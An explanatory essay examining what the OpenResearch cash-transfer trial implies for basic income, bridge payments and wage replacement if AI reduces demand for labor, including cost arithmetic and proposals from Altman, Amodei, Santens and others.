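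One of her explanations is that improvement is easier from a low starting point. A program can raise high school graduation rates much more where few people graduate than where nearly everyone does. Money also buys more in poorer countries.

Her other explanation draws on microfinance, the practice of making small loans to poor people. These loans help only when borrowers cannot get money elsewhere but could use it productively. A farmer who has land but cannot afford seed fits that description, and cash would let the farmer work more. But an American who cannot work because of a severely disabled child may need help that $1,000 a month does not buy.

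Vivalt described this as an intuition from interviews with participants. The survey results give it some support because recipients reported no significant reduction in barriers to employment, such as a lack of transportation or childcare. If a shortage of cash had been the main thing keeping them out of work, those barriers should have fallen.

### Would it be fine if AI left many people without work?

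When Greenberg asked whether it was a bad sign that recipients worked less, Vivalt answered that how people spend their time shows what they value. She then asked him to imagine that AI "does really take off" and many people cannot find work. Maybe that would be fine, she said, if they had other things they wanted to do. Her remark was brief and tentative, and she did not present it as a finding of the study.

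The study supports it in one respect. Some recipients gave up paid work when they could afford to, and their leisure time increased more than any other use of time, so they did value something else above the extra earnings. But they chose to work less, and someone who loses a job to AI has no such choice. Most people who received the extra $1,000 a month still worked.

It is also unclear what recipients wanted to do instead. In surveys, they reported almost no change in time spent on hobbies, volunteering or seeing friends. But they had only an hour or two a week to spare, so large changes were unlikely, and the result is weak evidence of what people with no job at all would do. Better evidence comes from Cook County, where applicants chose a new job or promotion as a priority far more often than relaxing or having fun, which came near the bottom of a list of 16 options. People who are short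 of money may want a job mainly for the pay, though, and could answer differently if their income were secure.

Other evidence suggests that work matters to people for more than the pay. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients came to value work more than the control group did, and to think less of people who do not work. Money and free time may not make up for losing a job if it also means losing other people's respect. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026), which covers a global survey, makes a similar point in its headline, although what people say they want is weaker evidence than what they do.

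The well-being results are the closest the study comes to a direct test. After the first year, recipients had more money and slightly more free time than the control group but were no more satisfied with their lives. They were not clearly less satisfied either, so working a little less did them no obvious harm when they chose to do so and could look for another job.

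## What can the study say about an economy in which AI replaces workers?

Sam Altman wanted research on basic income because he expected technology to keep eliminating traditional jobs while creating enormous wealth. He wrote this in January 2016 on the blog of the startup incubator Y Combinator, where he was president. He was fairly confident that there would be some form of national basic income, but he first wanted evidence on questions such as whether people with a secure income would play video games or create new things. The OpenResearch trial partly answers that question for people who could find work, but Altman was worried about people who could not.

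### How Altman's view changed

Altman was already leaning toward shared ownership early in the trial. His March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a tax on large companies, payable in their own shares, and a tax on private land. Every adult would receive a yearly amount in cash and stock. In May 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute" on a podcast. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, everyone would get a portion of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use, resell or donate it.

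Altman went further in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, saying he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once did. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the interview to April 30, 2026. JBizNews quotes him calling a fixed cash payment useful but not enough, because "everybody's got to participate in the upside". Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, writes that he now prefers collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, reported in June that he had also met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund holding stock in AI companies.

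Altman does not appear to have said publicly that the study changed his mind. JBizNews introduces his remarks with "Even with those results", but the reporter made that connection. Altman published his 2021 proposal about four months after the payments began, before the study had results.

The change is also smaller than it sounds, because a fund that paid every adult a regular cash dividend would still be a UBI, with a different source of money and a payment that rose and fell with company profits. Giving people a share of computing power would be a bigger change, since they would have to sell it to pay rent and its price could fall as chips improve. Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind could leave citizens dependent on companies, and argues for public legislation and progressive taxes instead.

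### Labor supply and labor demand

The OpenResearch study measured labor supply, meaning how much people choose to work, but automation threatens labor demand, meaning how much work employers want to pay for. A fall in either can reduce employment, but the consequences are very different.

Suppose a town has 100 workers and 100 jobs. If a cash payment leads four people to quit, four jobs go unfilled unless employers raise wages or find workers elsewhere. Now suppose AI eliminates 30 of the jobs, so 100 people compete for the remaining 70. If four of them stop looking, others take the jobs they might have had. Employment stays at 70, and the town produces as much as it would have if the four had kept looking.

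The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz extends this argument to an extreme case. He counts the fall in work as a drawback today because he presumes that most jobs produce something useful. But if large groups of people could no longer do anything worth paying for, he argues, their work would itself be a drawback, and we could learn little about that world from a trial like this one. He still wants more cash experiments, especially long ones.

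Mowshowitz is right about the extreme case, but the study is more useful for less extreme ones, in which AI could lower many people's wages without eliminating their jobs. A $12,000 annual payment equals 40% of a $30,000 salary, but 60% if the salary falls to $20,000. Quitting would then be more tempting, so the trial's estimate of how much less people work would probably be too low, though still a useful starting point.

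Some people who expect AI to disrupt many jobs still do not expect work to disappear. Santens, in *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, puts the realistic range of disruption at 10% to 25%. The estimates he collects mostly measure how many jobs AI could affect, not how many people end up unemployed. But if he is roughly right, most adults would still have work, and how they respond to cash would still matter.

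Gizmodo's *Sam Altman-Funded Study Finds UBI Won’t Save Us From AI* drew a much firmer conclusion, that the payments could never replace a job. This is mostly arithmetic, since $1,000 a month is less than most full-time jobs pay. The article also notes that recipients did not find better jobs or invest significantly in education, which the trial did find. The headline combines two proposals that need separate evidence: giving people cash while they move to new work, and giving them cash as a lasting replacement for wages.

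### Is AI already reducing employment?

The available evidence points to a problem for young workers rather than a general collapse in jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Other changes since 2022, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of these gaps.

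The latest US unemployment rate available in early June 2026 was 4.3%, according to Huamani. So for now, most American workers are in an economy more like the one during the trial than the one Mowshowitz describes. The bridge proposal is the more urgent of the two, particularly for people starting their careers.

### Cash as a bridge to new work

The trial is fairly relevant to bridge payments, which support people for a limited time while they retrain or look for a suitable job. It lasted three years, long enough to finish many vocational courses or a two-year degree, yet recipients' wages did not rise and their college enrollment hardly changed. If a lack of money were the main obstacle to better work, $1,000 a month should have raised wages or enrollment.

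The participants in the OpenResearch study were low-income adults aged 40 or younger, not displaced workers. A 50-year-old bookkeeper whose occupation is disappearing has more reason to retrain, but fewer working years in which to recover the cost of a course. She may also need cash quickly to pay her mortgage. It is hard to say whether cash would help her more than it helped the participants. Retraining also works only if employers still want the new skill when she finishes, which cash cannot guarantee.

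Many current proposals therefore tie support to job loss. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has been among the most prominent executives calling for such support. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he said the government would probably need to provide for people during a transition, and suggested taxing AI companies. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) favors training grants, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan, of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposes another scheme for workers whom AI displaces.

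Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's own proposals, divides the response by the level of unemployment:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | training grants, wage insurance, incentives to keep workers, and wider access to investment accounts that could include stakes in AI companies |
| About 10% | expanded unemployment insurance, help for particular sectors and relief for basic needs |
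| Unprecedented | lasting income replacement, perhaps through basic income, public wealth funds or shared equity |

The thresholds are a sensible way to avoid paying for a crisis that may not come, but a national average can hide a serious problem in one group. For example, unemployment could stay below 5% while young people in a few occupations struggle to start their careers. Anthropic acknowledges that governments should also watch wages, labor force participation and underemployment.

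Google has funded guaranteed income pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) interviewed Eli Tan, one of the New York Times reporters who followed recipients. One mother enrolled in community college while helping to support the mother and sister who had moved in with her. Others could afford a dinner out or a child's birthday party at an amusement park. Tan thought these things "made all the difference" and would not appear in economic data. He may well be right, but his impressions cannot show what would have happened without the money. He also describes people living on assistance rather than workers who had lost jobs to AI, and one year is too short to tell whether any improvement lasts.

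A better test of the bridge proposal would enroll people soon after they lost jobs in occupations where AI is reducing demand for workers. Researchers could randomly assign them to cash, wage insurance or training of equal cost, then follow their earnings for several years. Anthropic has committed $200 million to a fund for research trials and policy evaluations, which would be enough to pay for an experiment on the scale of OpenResearch's.

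### Cash as a replacement for wages

A lasting replacement for wages raises different questions, mainly how much to pay and how to fund it. The trial's $12,000 a year equaled about 40% of participants' average household income, but they received it on top of their earnings. An average household left with only the payment would have about 60% less income than before. If the payment were universal, a household with two adults would receive $24,000, or about 80% of its old income.

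The gap is much wider for people with better-paid jobs. A single worker who lost an $80,000 salary would get 15% of it back. Recent AI systems can do many kinds of office work, so the people who lose jobs may be better paid than the participants were.

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the 258.3 million American adults counted in the 2020 census would cost $3.1 trillion a year, a little under 11% of 2024 GDP. This is the gross cost, which includes money the government would collect back from the same people.

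Suppose the government also charges an extra 50 cents in tax on each dollar a person earns, until the extra tax equals the $12,000 payment. Someone with no earnings gains the full $12,000. Someone earning $10,000 pays $5,000 in extra tax and gains $7,000, while someone earning $24,000 breaks even. The net cost is the total gained by people earning less than $24,000, and people earning more would have to cover it.

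The difference between gross and net cost can be very large. Santens cites a working paper by Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach on a UBI of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child, with a similar 50% phaseout. They estimate its net cost at $605 billion to $649 billion a year, or just over 2% of GDP. Based on 2020 census figures, the gross cost would be about $4.7 trillion, more than seven times the net cost.

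Santens is right that the gross cost is not the burden on taxpayers, but the lower net cost depends on a tax that the OpenResearch study did not test. Under a 50% phaseout, someone who earned another $100 would keep at most $50, which gives them a further reason to work less. Supporters therefore cannot cite the lower net cost and also assume the modest fall in work that the study measured without the tax.

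Mass unemployment would also raise the net cost. The table shows a hypothetical group of ten adults who each receive $12,000 under the 50% phaseout. At first, two earn $12,000 and eight earn well above the break-even point. AI then eliminates three of the eight better-paid jobs.

| | Before | After three people lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Net cost | $12,000 | $48,000 |
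| People above the break-even point | 8 | 5 |
| Net cost for each of them | $1,500 | $9,600 |

The gross cost does not change, but the net cost quadruples and fewer people are left to pay it. An estimate based on 2024 incomes is therefore a poor guide to what a UBI would cost after widespread job losses. If wages shrink that much, most of the money would have to come from the owners of companies and other capital.

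### Could AI's profits pay for it?

If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, Amodei expects a significant fraction of the workforce to need long-term income support. He suggests funding a UBI or something similar by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, and expects fast growth to provide the tax base. But investors usually owe capital gains tax only when they sell, so revenue could swing widely while households needed the same amount every month. Altman has also moved toward taxing wealth. Angelo (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* that Altman proposed a large new tax on rich people along with a four-day workweek.

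Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates how capable AI would have to be for its profits to fund a UBI. His model divides the economy into many tasks that machines can gradually take over, and it assumes that tasks depend on one another, so strong performance in some cannot fully make up for weak performance in others. He finds that even if no new jobs appeared, AI profits could fund a UBI worth 11% of GDP once AI was about five to six times as productive as existing automation. That amount is almost exactly the gross cost of giving every adult $12,000 a year.

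The result makes the proposal look more realistic, but it is a calculation rather than a forecast. There is no agreed way to measure AI's productivity relative to existing automation across an economy. The government would also have to collect its share of the profits, which could be difficult if companies moved them abroad or passed the gains to customers as lower prices.

According to Santens, the journalist Eduardo Porter argued in The Guardian in 2025 that UBI is unnecessary if AI leaves plenty of work, and that if it doesn't, taxing consumption to pay for UBI would be "ridiculous". Porter put the cost of giving everyone the median income at $14 trillion. He prefers wage subsidies for low-income workers, with heavier taxes on capital.

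Santens replies that UBI is a floor beneath people's other income and was never meant to replace every paycheck. He would fund it from many sources, including taxes on land and wealth, and would require large corporations to issue new stock each year to a national fund. He also argues that giving people money to spend would support demand and preserve some jobs.

Porter has a point about consumption taxes, because people living mainly on a UBI would pay part of it back whenever they bought something. But this only affects the choice of tax, and Porter himself supports taxing capital. His wage subsidies also have an obvious weakness if work disappears, since people without jobs would get nothing from them. Santens's reply has a weakness too, because a floor of $16,000 would keep many people out of poverty but fall far short of an ordinary salary. He and Porter largely agree that it would not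 replace one.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that countries already know how to support people without jobs, and that more productive technology makes doing so easier. Most Americans do not have a job at any given time, counting children, retired people and full-time caregivers. His argument is a useful answer to the claim that mass unemployment would require an entirely new system, though unemployment benefits would have to last far longer than they usually do now.

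*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares UBI's rivals more systematically. It assesses eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The criteria are welfare, people's agency, feasibility and how well each policy would hold up in different futures. The DeepMind Institute published the essay, and the institute's pieces do not represent Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

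DeepMind also lists a research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, which used automated agents to assess 24 measures. It recommends phasing in support based on a negative income tax. This tax can leave each person with the same net income as a UBI combined with higher taxes, but with far less money passing through the government. The American experiments of 1968 to 1980 tested this kind of tax, so they provide more direct evidence of its effect on work than the OpenResearch study does, although their data are weaker.
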